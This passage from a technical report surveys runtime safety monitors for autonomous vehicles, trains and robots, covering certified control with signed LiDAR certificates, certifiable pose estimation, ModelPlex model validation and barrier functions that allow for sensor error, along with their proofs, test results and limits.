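The nearest analogue is to transform the image in a way that should not change the answer, such as mirroring it or brightening it slightly. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. If the network finds a pedestrian in the mirrored image but not in the original, at least one of the two answers is wrong, which is a reason for the monitor to block the action.

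If the answers agree, the check establishes much less. A network that overlooks a person in dark clothes may also overlook them in the mirrored image. The checker can test whether the two answers match, but not whether they are correct. In the graph test, a program that has given a wrong answer can do no better than guess in each round. Mirroring does not force the network to guess, so a consistent mistake can pass every time, and twenty transformations may provide no more protection than one.

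The checker could also create an image with a known answer by pasting a pedestrian into the scene. A network that misses the pasted figure is unreliable in that scene. But a network that finds it may still have missed a real person in the original image. The graph checker does not have this problem because its test questions are about the original two graphs.

For some mathematical problems, the link between inputs is even stronger. Arora and Barak present a result by Richard Lipton on the permanent, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. To find the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix *A*, one picks a random matrix *R* and runs the program on *A* + *R*, *A* + 2*R* and so on up to *A* + (*n* + 1)*R*. With arithmetic modulo a suitable prime, each of these is a completely random matrix. The permanent of *A* + *tR* is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *n*, so the *n* + 1 results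 determine it, and its value at *t* = 0 is the permanent of *A*.

Suppose a program fails on one in every 1,000 matrices of size 10 × 10. The method needs eleven runs, and all of them are right with a probability of at least 98.9%. It therefore turns the program's average error rate into a guarantee for the particular input *A*, even if the program always fails on *A* itself.

A similar result would be very useful for a perception monitor, because developers can measure a network's average error rate but need assurance about the car's current camera image. This would require an exact formula that computes the answer for one image from the answers for random images. Nobody has such a formula, and there is little reason to expect one, since a random image is just noise.

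### Random algorithms and late alarms

McConnell and colleagues identify two further limits, which apply even when the right answer has an exact definition.

A Monte Carlo algorithm makes random choices, finishes within a fixed time and returns the right answer with some minimum probability, say 3/4. Suppose it also returned a witness whenever it was right, and a deterministic checker could test the witness about as quickly as the algorithm runs. One could then repeat the algorithm until a witness passed the check. This would never give a wrong answer and would take at most 4/3 attempts on average, so it would be about as fast as the original algorithm.

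For many problems nobody has such an algorithm. One example in the survey is the minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. A very fast Monte Carlo algorithm exists, but McConnell and colleagues knew of no witness. Their argument does not prove that any particular problem lacks a witness, and it does not apply to checkers that may err with a small probability, such as Freivalds' test. Still, it means that designers of a monitor that estimates collision risk by random simulation will usually have to include the simulation's error probability in the safety calculation.

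The other limit applies to checks that must catch an error immediately. A priority queue stores items and returns the smallest one, removing it from the queue. Route planners use such queues to decide which path to explore next. McConnell and colleagues consider a checker that passes requests to an untrusted queue and must confirm each answer before it is used. They prove that for *n* insertions followed by *n* removals, any checker that works by comparing items needs at least (1/5)*n* log₂ *n* comparisons, or about four million for a million items. The queue's own work also grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, so on large inputs checking reduces the work by at most a constant factor.

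Checking takes much less work if the checker can report errors late. Suppose the queue holds 3, 5 and 8 and wrongly returns 5 as the smallest. The checker records that everything still in the queue must be at least 5. When the 3 comes out, the checker finds that it is below 5 and reports the error. This adds a small, roughly constant amount of work per operation, but the planner has already used the wrong answer by the time the checker reports it.

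The program can also reduce the computation needed for immediate checking by returning more information. An ordered dictionary, for example, can find where a new item belongs among the stored ones. If the program returns the next larger item, the checker needs only two comparisons to confirm that the new item belongs just before it. The checker still catches every error immediately, without doing the search itself. When checking seems to require too much computation, designers can consider whether the untrusted program could supply more evidence.

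### Three different obstacles

People who say nobody can check a neural network's answer may mean any of three problems, each of which needs a different solution.

Checking may be too slow, as with the priority queue. Faster hardware, a later deadline or more output from the program can solve this.

Some answers have no known witness, such as the answer that two graphs are not isomorphic. A mathematical discovery could supply one, and the Blum-Kannan checker shows that another kind of check may work in the meantime. AI is now speeding up such discoveries. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 major open problems, although none of the results brings P versus NP closer to being resolved.

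An answer may also be uncheckable because nobody can write the specification, as with recognising pedestrians. A definition of "pedestrian" would have to handle a person pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter, a passenger stepping off a bus and a face on an advertising poster. People can label recorded images, but those labels don't give the correct answer for the next image the system receives. A faster computer or a new theorem wouldn't solve this, because there is no exact statement to prove.

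McConnell and colleagues show that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a certifying counterpart that is about as fast. In Mehlhorn's version, the witness consists of the program's text, that proof and a record of the run. The theorem does not apply to a pedestrian detector, which cannot be proved correct because it has no specification.

A cryptographic proof of execution can replace the record of the run. The computer that runs the network also produces evidence that a particular network turned a particular image into a particular output, and a verifier can check this evidence without repeating the whole computation. The method works because "the output of this network on this image" is an exact specification.

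Such a proof protects against a faulty chip or an attacker who swaps the network for another, but it does not show that the output is true. If the network overlooks a pedestrian and outputs "no pedestrian", the proof is still valid because the network was computed correctly. The proof also does not show that the image came from the car's camera, which requires a separate safeguard such as a digital signature from the camera.

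### Checking the action instead of the answer

With the certificates that Jackson and colleagues propose, a monitor checks evidence about the action, so it may not have to verify the network's answer. The braking car needs 43.3 m of clear road. A designer can write a specification for that, and the car does not have to establish whether the image contains a pedestrian.

Laser readings can give the monitor checkable evidence that a car's path is clear. A reflection from a point 50 m away shows that the line to that point was clear, and enough such lines across the path rule out any obstacle too large to fit between them. The controller can use any network to select the readings, as long as omitting those that show an obstacle leaves a gap that the monitor will detect.

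The work can be divided between checking the output and proving properties of the program in advance. Mehlhorn's slides give the example of a sorting program, which must put its items in order without losing or changing any. The order is easy to check by reading the output. Checking that the items are still the same is as hard as sorting them, but this is usually easy to prove in advance if the program moves items only by swapping two of them. In Jackson and colleagues' design, the monitor checks during the run that the readings cover the path, while signatures from the sensor units ensure that nobody has altered the readings.

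The approach fails if the available evidence does not imply that the action is safe. Suppose the road is clear but someone stands 2 m from the car's path. At 1.5 m/s this person reaches it in 1.3 s, while the car needs 3.8 s to stop. A monitor that assumes anything beside the road might move into it would stop the car for every lamp post. To avoid that, it has to distinguish people from lamp posts, which again requires specifying what a pedestrian is. The same problem arises when safety depends on what something means, such as a traffic light or a police officer's hand signal.

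The check can also fail when the road is safe but the sensors cannot provide evidence of this, for example in thick fog or when a wet road reflects too little laser light. The monitor must then refuse the action, but the fallback may be dangerous too, since sudden braking on a motorway could cause a collision with the car behind.

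## Formal proof with a prototype: certificates built from sensor readings

A monitor that checks evidence for an action needs rules for what counts as enough evidence. Jackson and colleagues wrote such rules for a self-driving car, in an approach they call certified control. They proved that evidence meeting one set of these rules excludes obstacles above a certain size, and they tried the approach on a model car.

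### Why the monitor does not interpret the scene itself

Jackson and colleagues rejected a monitor with its own perception because they think it can't be verifiable, tolerant (few false alarms) and sensitive (few missed violations) at the same time.

Automatic emergency braking uses radar and may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about which road user must act to avoid a collision, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only because it uses the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

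*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a partial counterexample to this argument's assumption that good perception is always too complex to verify. Its monitor uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm without a neural network. The algorithm follows each column of laser readings upwards from the road and reports an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring readings changes by more than a set angle. The paper proves how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. For the paper's simulated car, the proof guarantees that the monitor detects the rear of a sedan, 0.75 m high, from about 21 m away. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² can then avoid hitting it at speeds up to 17.7 m/s.

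Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison with the labels flagged 163 as possible misses. After inspecting these, the researchers judged that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to labels larger than the object and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces.

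This monitor has its own perception, with a proof for its core, and good sensitivity in clear weather. Its tolerance is less certain because the proof does not cover the parts of the algorithm that reduce false alarms. The proof also assumes that no dust, smoke, fog or rain interferes with the beams. Jackson and colleagues based their argument on snow, which is outside those assumptions, so their claim is plausible for bad weather but too strong as a general rule.

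### What the controller hands over

A certificate contains the proposed action, the sensor readings the controller selected and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic key that the controller does not have, so the controller can leave readings out but cannot alter or invent them. A signed reading can still be wrong, because the signature only proves which sensor it came from.

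Leaving the selection to the controller solves the problem with snow, because the controller can run a complicated filter to remove the reflections from snowflakes. If the filter also removes the reflections from a fallen branch, the monitor can detect the gap in the evidence without any model of snow or branches.

### The LiDAR certificate

The main example uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever reflects its beams. The proposed action is to continue in the lane. The certificate lists the selected points in horizontal rows and gives a nominal height for each row.

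The beams spread out from the scanner, so the monitor first projects every point along its beam onto an upright plane at the stopping distance. A point twice as far away as the plane and 1 m to the right of centre counts as 0.5 m to the right. The monitor then checks three conditions:

- **Distance:** every point is at least the stopping distance ahead.
- **Spread:** each row reaches from the left edge of the lane to the right edge, and the rows reach from the top to the bottom of a rectangle that represents the lane's cross-section.
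- **Density:** neighbouring points in a row are at most *g* apart, neighbouring row heights are at most *h* apart, and each point is within *e* of its row's height.

Suppose the braking car, which needs 43.3 m to stop, is in a lane 3.5 m wide. One row has 15 points spaced 0.25 m apart. The permitted gap *g* is 0.3 m, and the row passes. Now a branch 30 m ahead blocks two neighbouring beams. If the controller includes those two readings, the distance condition fails, because 30 m is less than 43.3 m. If it omits them, the points on either side are 0.75 m apart, and the density condition fails. Omitting even one point would leave a gap of 0.5 m, which is also too wide.

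The general guarantee depends on what Jackson and colleagues call the line segment lemma, which concerns a series of points on a line between a left and a right edge. If the first point is within *g* of the left edge, the last is within *g* of the right edge, and each point is within *g* of the next, then every segment longer than *g* between the edges contains at least one of the points.

The proof follows a path from the left edge, through the points in order, to the right edge. No step is longer than *g*. The path begins on one side of the segment and ends on the other, so if no point were inside the segment, a single step would have to cross all of it. That step would be longer than *g*, a contradiction. The same argument works for the monitor's actual rule, which requires each row to reach or pass both edges.

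An obstacle wider than *g* and tall enough to cover part of a row must therefore block at least one beam in the certificate. That beam's reading would be shorter than the stopping distance, so the distance condition would fail. If the obstacle is closer than the plane, it blocks a wider angle, so it cannot fit between the beams either.

### What the proofs cover

The safety argument has two mathematical parts. One shows that the monitor's code implements the three conditions, and the other shows that the conditions exclude obstacles above a given size.

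Jackson and colleagues proved the first part by hand. They wrote logical statements between the lines of the program describing what must be true at each point, then showed that each follows from the one before. This was fairly easy because the program follows the specification closely. Their proof covers a revised version of the code, while the model car ran an earlier version in which the monitor sorted the points itself. They describe the two versions as functionally indistinguishable, since the revision only moved the sorting to the controller.

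For the second part, they also checked the lemma with Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical formulas. It found none for any number of points from 3 to 99. The hand proof covers any number of points, but both the proof and the Z3 check deal only with points on a single line. Extending the result to obstacles with both width and height requires a further argument.

That further argument contains a small error in a step that Z3 did not check. Jackson and colleagues state that the certificate excludes obstacles wider than *g* and taller than *h* + *e*. But the points in one row may lie *e* above their nominal height while those in the row below lie *e* below theirs, which leaves a vertical gap of *h* + 2*e*. With rows 0.4 m apart and a permitted deviation of 0.1 m, the stated limit is 0.5 m, but a board 0.55 m tall could fit between the rows without blocking a beam. Replacing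 *e* with 2*e* corrects the bound.

The guarantee also depends on where the limits come from. Jackson and colleagues list the permitted gaps, the lane edges and the stopping distance among the certificate's parameters, and their program takes them as inputs. If an untrusted controller could choose these values, it could set a permitted gap to 10 m. The monitor must therefore store the limits itself, and it must either get the speed and the lane's position from a trusted source or check them separately. The model car could not measure its speed accurately enough, so the prototype always uses the stopping distance at top speed, which removes the need for a trusted speed reading.

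The main physical assumption is that nothing stands between the scanner and a distant point that reflects its beam. Bansal and colleagues list extremely reflective, transparent and absorbent surfaces as exceptions to their assumption about laser beams. The first two are also dangerous here. For example, a mirror-like panel can deflect a beam towards a distant wall, so the scanner reports a clear path through the panel. An absorbent surface is less of a problem for a certificate because it returns no reading and leaves a gap, though a detector that looks for reflections would miss it.

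The beams also clear a pyramid-shaped region with its tip at the scanner, but the car needs a clear path as wide as itself. In the example above, the cleared region is 3.5 m wide at 43.3 m but only 0.8 m wide at 10 m. For the first 22 m, it is narrower than a 1.8 m wide car. On a straight road, earlier certificates will have covered this part of the path when it was further ahead, which is enough for stationary obstacles. A cyclist who enters from the side 10 m ahead could be in the car's path but outside the region the current certificate clears.

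The conditions can also cause false alarms on an empty road. A beam that hits nothing within the scanner's range returns no point. The road surface reflects the lowest beams, but beams near the top of the rectangle may return points only if something beyond the clear stretch reflects them. Without those points, the spread condition fails.

### Tests on a model car

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car with a scanner with 16 rows of beams. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow. With suitable settings, the controller left out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead.

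Jackson and colleagues then changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles. In these tests, plastic cables stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and blocked the action. Jackson and colleagues give no counts or error rates, so the tests show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, a ratio of almost 70. However, 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues wrote only the other 98, about three times as many as for the monitor. The difference would be much greater for a controller with a large neural network. The monitor's count leaves out Python, which has to run the 32 lines correctly. For a real car, Jackson and colleagues would expect a language better suited to verification, such as a safe subset of C.

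Jackson and colleagues described an earlier version in 2020 that shows more clearly which obstacles such a monitor can exclude. With one choice of permitted gap, a certificate ruled out anything at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, and anything at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At 96 m, it could therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. This weakens the comparison with simple monitors, which they criticise for missing motorcycles. Designers can require denser points, but the certificate then grows beyond its average size of 3 kilobytes and takes longer to check.

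### Signing the readings

The LiDAR prototype does not sign its points, but Jackson and colleagues measured how long it would take to sign and verify 100 of them. A method that uses a secret shared by the scanner and the monitor took 1.4 ms. Ed25519, a fast public-key method, took 18.1 ms, and the older public-key methods RSA and DSS took 506 ms and 806 ms.

A monitor that runs twenty times a second has 50 ms for each check. Ed25519 would fit within that limit for 100 points, but 300 points would take about 54 ms at the same speed per point. The shared secret is the practical choice, although the scanner and the monitor must first exchange it without revealing it to the controller.

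A controller can still reuse an old reading with a genuine signature, taken before an obstacle appeared. To prevent this, Jackson and colleagues had the sensor sign a timestamp with each image in a separate test with camera images. The monitor accepted an image only if it was newer than the previous one and less than 0.8 s old, and it stopped the car if no certificate arrived for 0.8 s. The monitor caught all four kinds of faulty controller they tried, which proposed wrong lane lines, altered the data, sent old images or sent nothing.

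At 20 m/s a car travels 16 m in 0.8 s, and the stopping distance has to include those 16 m. The braking example allows a total delay of only 0.5 s, so it would need a stricter age limit.

### Lane lines and the ground

The LiDAR certificate takes the lane's position as given. Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate to check that position. It contains a camera image, two curves for the lane edges as seen from above, the transformation between that view and the camera's view, and brightness thresholds for finding painted lines.

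The monitor first tests whether the two curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US motorway. It then picks out edges and bright areas in the image and finds where they best match the shape of each proposed line. The match must be strong enough and lie on the proposed line.

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system that uses a neural network to find lanes. The monitor caught several wrong lane positions, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct positions because other cars hid the lines at a traffic light or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 s on a laptop, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 m. They consider this too slow for a product but expect that optimisation would make it fast enough.

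The guarantee is weaker than for the LiDAR certificate. Jackson and colleagues had not formally verified this monitor, which has 325 lines of code including library calls. It also relies on a transformation and thresholds supplied by the controller. A wrong transformation could make two lines that are not parallel on the road look parallel from above. Even a perfect match proves only that the image contains suitable lines, and whether those lines mark a lane is a matter of convention.

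In one case they discuss, a Tesla appears to have mistaken sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier for a lane line. They found that their parallel-line test would reject the lane in that image, but a similar reflection could pass. They therefore added LiDAR readings of the proposed lines so the monitor can check whether the lines lie on the ground. To test this, they made one lane line from tape on the floor and the other from tape on a raised platform. The lines looked right in the camera image, but the monitor rejected them.

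To make this check, the monitor needs the position of the ground. The controller estimates the ground plane with an algorithm that repeatedly fits planes to random samples of points. The certificate contains no evidence that the result is correct, so this algorithm stays in the trusted base. Moving it into the monitor would not help much, because it is too complex to verify easily and the monitor receives only the points in the certificate. Jackson and colleagues hope to have the controller add low-lying points as evidence for the estimate. Until then, a wrong estimate on a steep or uneven road could make the monitor's check give the wrong result.

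### Train signs

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied the idea to an autonomous train in a shunting yard. The train has to distinguish three German signs that look alike. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to proceed. Mistaking something else for Sh1 could send the train onto an occupied track.

A neural network finds the signs. Its certificate contains the image, the type of sign, and a box around the sign. Each of the three signs shows two similar shapes, angled at 0° on Sh0, 45° on Sh1 and 90° on Wn7. The monitor crops the image to the box, finds the outlines in it, and looks for two that have similar areas and angles, have suitable heights and widths, do not overlap, and are within 18° of the expected angle.

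Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images, made by pasting altered pictures of signs onto scenes filmed from trains.

| Network | False detections, without → with monitor | Correct detections, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3.2 million parameters) | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 |
| Medium (11.2 million) | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 |
| Large (25.9 million) | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 |

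*Results of Roßbach and Leuschel on images containing 43,638 signs.*

The monitor removed almost every false detection but also rejected 10% to 15% of the correct ones. A check took 0.7 ms, less time than the network took to run. These rates may differ in real yards, because the test images came from a small number of base pictures.

This monitor does some perception itself, using functions from OpenCV, a large image-processing library, to find outlines in pixels and fit lines to them. These functions are now part of the trusted base, which the original design was meant to keep free of interpretation. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the code. A proof would show only that the monitor applies the six conditions correctly. An image can still meet all six without containing the sign, as happened in one of the remaining false detections.

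The monitor also cannot catch a sign that the network misses, since no certificate exists for it. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) later showed how much this matters by simulating a train that used the network and a map of the signals. If the network reported no signal where the map showed one, a separate safety mechanism stopped the train. In this setup, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe without the certificate monitor, but only 63.0% were safe with it.

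The monitor again removed every false detection, but the number of correct detections fell from 9,155 to 2,094. In the dangerous runs, the train first detected a signal that allowed it to proceed, and this detection passed the check against the map. The signal then changed to stop. The network could detect the change, but the monitor rejected the detection, and the train drove past the signal.

A rejected certificate makes the car brake in Jackson and colleagues' design, but here it removed a reason to brake. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of runs were safe, close to the original figure. A monitor of this kind should therefore require evidence for "go" signals but not for "stop" signals.

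### Proofs for position estimates

Another line of research checks the calculation that turns sensor data into an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A robot often has to find this pose by fitting a stored shape to measured points. Fast programs improve an initial guess step by step, but they may stop at a pose that fits better than all nearby ones and is still far from the best.

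Certifiable algorithms add a proof that no better fit exists. Researchers call this a certificate of optimality. In this report it is a witness, because it concerns the program's answer, not the safety of an action.

*Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) represents the pose as a list of numbers *x*, the error of the fit as *x*ᵀ*Cx*, and the rules for a valid pose as equations of the form *x*ᵀ*A*ᵢ*x* = *b*ᵢ. The witness for a proposed pose *x̂* is a set of numbers λᵢ. The checker computes the matrix *H* = *C* + Σλᵢ*A*ᵢ and tests whether *Hx̂* = 0 and whether *z*ᵀ*Hz* ≥ 0 for every *z*.

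If both hold, *x̂* is the best possible fit. For any valid pose *x*, the error *x*ᵀ*Cx* equals *x*ᵀ*Hx* − Σλᵢ*b*ᵢ. The first term is never negative, so the error is at least −Σλᵢ*b*ᵢ. The first term is zero at *x̂*, so *x̂* reaches this lower bound.

Finding the λᵢ is the hard part, and sometimes they do not exist. The method replaces the original problem with an easier one, called a relaxation, whose minimum may be lower than any valid pose can reach. Without a witness, the monitor would have to reject even the best pose, which is a false alarm. *PnP* (2026) notes that tighter relaxations exist for locating a camera but need far more computation. The survey *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (2026) describes a similar way to check a camera position found by any fast method.

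Holmes and colleagues tested their checker on a recorded stereo-camera sequence, in which neural networks found and matched points between images. It confirmed every pose estimate in less than 2 ms. Confirming that the program had chosen the best set of matching points took longer. About 94% of these attempts succeeded, taking between 0.35 and 1 s, while failed attempts took 2 to 4.6 s. A monitor for a fast vehicle could not wait that long, so it would need to hand over to the fallback after a fixed time.

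The checker never confirmed a suboptimal answer in the simulations. This is an experimental result, because the program tests the conditions only up to small rounding tolerances.

An optimal answer can still be wrong if the assumptions about sensor error are wrong. In a simulation by Holmes and colleagues, half of the proposed matches between two sets of points were false, but the optimal solution accepted every match when the assumed noise was at least thirty times too high. Shaikewitz, Nguyen and Carlone (2025), in *Category-Level Object Shape and Pose Estimation in Less Than a Millisecond*, can check a pose knowing only the type of object, such as a bottle, but they assume that errors in the points supplied by a neural network follow a bell curve of a known size. If the network marks the wrong part of the bottle, the proof shows only that the pose is the best fit to the wrong points.

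*Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) addresses this gap with two tests on the final result. The first checks whether the object's stored 3D model, placed at the estimated pose, fits the measured points. The second checks whether the points determine a single pose. The paper proves that if both tests pass, the estimate is within a stated distance of the true pose.

Both tests are necessary. If a scanner sees only part of a cap, several poses may fit the points equally well, so a good fit does not show which pose is right. This is another case of different states producing the same readings. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) uses only the first kind of test and therefore offers no formal guarantee.

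Another approach is to state in advance which inputs are good enough. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) derives conditions on the correct measurements under which an algorithm's estimate must be close to the truth. If most measurements are wrong, the algorithm has to return several estimates, and the guarantee is only that at least one is close. A monitor would then have to choose an action that is safe for all of them. It would also have to confirm the conditions without knowing which measurements are correct.

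These methods suit a robot that handles known parts, because an engineer can supply an exact model of each part. They do not solve pedestrian recognition, because pedestrians have no fixed shape.

### What a certificate leaves open

The LiDAR certificate rules out only obstacles that are both wide and tall enough. A thin pole may stand between two points in every row, and a horizontal bar, such as a car park barrier, may fall between two rows. A slanted object can also be missed. More points in each row make poles easier to detect, but the scanner's rows are at fixed angles, so the controller cannot add rows to detect a distant bar.

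The certificate also contains no information about what an object is, so the monitor stops the car for a paper bag that blocks the same beams as a falling rock. Jackson and colleagues accept that a monitor may also stop the car because a fault in the controller produced a bad certificate. They consider this reasonable when stopping is safe, but harder to justify when the intervention is risky.

Some of these false alarms occur because the monitor checks each certificate separately. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining evidence over time, so that the monitor could accept a gap in one scan if later scans fill it. This would help in snow, because the flakes move between scans. It would also require a new proof that assumes a limit on how far a real obstacle can move in the meantime, since a child could run through a gap that the monitor has accepted.

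The approach requires that a program can decide whether an action is safe by evaluating a predicate on the certificate. The designer must therefore be able to explain, in terms of sensor readings, why the action is safe. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement conflicts with end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into steering commands. Such a network produces no argument to put in a certificate. A developer could add a separate program to collect the evidence, but the monitor would then block every action that this program could not justify, including correct ones.

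## Formal proof under a bounded sensor error

Jackson and colleagues' certificates suit conditions that sensor readings can show directly, such as a clear path. Many safety predicates instead depend on a speed, angle or position that the monitor has to estimate. If the estimate has a stated error bound, the monitor can consider every state the bound allows and admit an action only if the predicate holds for all of them.

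The braking monitor already does this with its threshold of 45.3 m. The worst case is easy to find with one uncertain quantity. A robot arm with five joints has five uncertain angles, and the worst combination depends on the arm's position and motion.

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2021) generalize the idea in *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty*. An observer, a program that tracks the state, returns a box that contains the true state, with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. A filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the machine safe for every possible state in the box.

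The box may extend past the edge of the safe region. Suppose a robot must stay within 10 m of its base and the box runs from 9.5 to 10.5 m. If the whole box was inside the limit at the start and the filter has worked since, the robot cannot be beyond 10 m, so the filter only has to check positions from 9.5 to 10 m. This avoids needless interventions, but it relies on the guarantee having held at every earlier step, because the filter does not check the robot's true position if the robot is already beyond 10 m.

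### A monitor derived from a proved model

The ModelPlex method turns a proved model of a machine into a monitor that checks whether the real machine behaves like the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to machines with imperfect sensors and actuators.

The model contains the controller's possible choices and the differential equations for the machine's motion. The engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every run of the model stays safe if it starts under stated assumptions. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that implies safety now and stays true after every step of the model. For the braking car, the invariant could be that the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance.

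After each step, the monitor tests whether any run of the model leads from the values before the step to the values after it. For example, if a quantity *x* in the model grows at the rate *x*² + *x*, it can change from 2 to 3 but not from 3 to 2. The prover converts this test into an arithmetic formula before the machine goes into use, so the monitor only has to insert numbers into it.

If each reading can be off by up to Δ, the monitor accepts two consecutive readings only if the model can go from some state within Δ of the first to some state within Δ of the second. The braking car covers 1 m between readings, so with a 2 m bound, any reading from 55 to 63 m can follow a reading of 60 m.

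Safety requires every possible state to be safe, so finding one possible explanation is not enough. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require a second proof before use, showing that the modelled controller, which decides from readings alone, always preserves the invariant for every state within Δ of the next reading. When the monitor finds an explanation, the model could have produced the new reading, so every state within Δ of that reading satisfies the invariant. If the sensor error stays within its bound, the true state is one of these.

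A passed check thus establishes that the machine satisfies the invariant now. It will stay safe only if it keeps behaving like the model, and a monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a slow departure from the model. Suppose the obstacle is a vehicle rolling towards the car at 2 m/s, and the readings are exact. The distance shrinks by 1.1 m per reading instead of 1 m. The monitor cannot detect this from any pair of readings, because it has to allow for differences of up to 4 m. The car continues until the reading falls below 45.3 m, but with the vehicle approaching, it needs about 51 m to stop.

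Mitsch and Platzer prove that after *n* passed checks, the true value may differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(*n* + 1), which is 40 m after nine checks in this example. Their second monitor avoids this build-up by tracking a range of possible true states. At each step it moves the range forward according to the model and keeps only the part that fits the new reading.

If the first reading is 100 m, the starting distance must be between 98 and 102 m. Each later reading, corrected for the distance driven, lowers the upper limit by 0.1 m. At the 41st step the upper limit falls below 98 m, so no state is consistent with all the readings. The car is then 54.9 m from the vehicle, so it can still stop.

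The fallback protects more reliably against bad commands than against model errors. A monitor can replace a bad command before it reaches the motors, but it can detect a physical departure from the model only after the departure has happened. The theorem about recovering from such a departure assumes that the fallback takes over from the point where the departure began.

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random actuator disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps accepted by the water tank monitor fitted the model, and the monitor accepted 93% of all steps that fitted it. For a train controller, the figures were 100% and 98%. The other 6% of accepted water tank steps were undetected departures from the model, but not necessarily safety violations, because a machine can depart slightly from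 its model and still be in a safe state.

Sensor error also makes the formulas longer. The formula for the water tank has 100 operators, while the one for a robot that avoids collisions has 10,980 because simplifying it hit a two-minute time limit. Even the longer formula is only arithmetic, which a processor can easily evaluate between two readings.

### Barrier functions with an allowance for error

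A barrier function *h* is zero or positive where the machine is safe and negative elsewhere. The ordinary barrier condition limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the safe region, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross.

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 m from an obstacle at distance *d*, and the controller sets the speed *v* directly. With *h* = *d* − 5 and α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 0.5(*d* − 5). At 25 m the speed limit is 10 m/s. A car that always drives at the limit halves its remaining margin every 1.4 s and never reaches the 5 m mark. If the 25 m estimate may be off by 2 m, the true distance could be as little as 23 m, so the limit drops to 9 m/s.

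This simple version ignores how hard the car can brake. Following the speed limit down from 10 m/s takes a deceleration of 5 m/s², which the car from the braking example can manage, but following it down from 20 m/s would take 10 m/s². A barrier function for a real car has to include the braking limit.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise the allowance for error. Let *c*(*x*, *u*) be d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) in state *x* under action *u*, so that the ordinary condition is *c* ≥ 0. If the estimate *x̂* is within ε of the true state, the robust condition is

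*c*(*x̂*, *u*) − ε(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃‖*u*‖) ≥ 0.

The three constants limit how steeply parts of *c* can change with the state. *L*₁ covers the effect of the machine's own motion on *h*, *L*₂ covers α(*h*), and *L*₃ covers the effect of each unit of control. In the car example, *L*₁ and *L*₃ are zero and *L*₂ is 0.5, so the deduction is 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s. The proof works because moving from the estimate to the true state cannot lower *c* by more than the deduction. The last term grows with the size of the action because a strong command is riskier when its effect depends on a state the monitor does not know exactly.

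Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe region limits a combination of its pitch angle and pitch rate. In the first test, they shifted the pitch readings by a constant 0.2. A filter with the ordinary condition let the Segway leave the safe region, while the robust filter, which allowed for an error of 0.2, kept it inside.

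In the second test, a regression model trained on 800 labelled examples estimated position and pitch from camera images. The ordinary filter failed again, and the robust one succeeded. The largest estimation error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it allowed for, so strictly speaking the proof did not cover that run.

The constants were also uncertain, because Dean and colleagues estimated them from the slopes between neighbouring grid points. This method can miss the steepest slope and so make the deduction too small. The tests therefore show that the allowance helps, but do not demonstrate a fully proved system.

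### When no action is safe in every possible state

In the car example, driving more slowly is safer in every possible state. Other machines may need opposite actions in states that the monitor cannot tell apart. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose position must stay between −1 and 1 but drifts away from 0, like a ball on a hilltop. The machine needs a push to the left near 1 and a push to the right near −1. If the estimate is 0 and the error bound is more than about 0.58, no single push satisfies the paper's barrier condition in every possible state.

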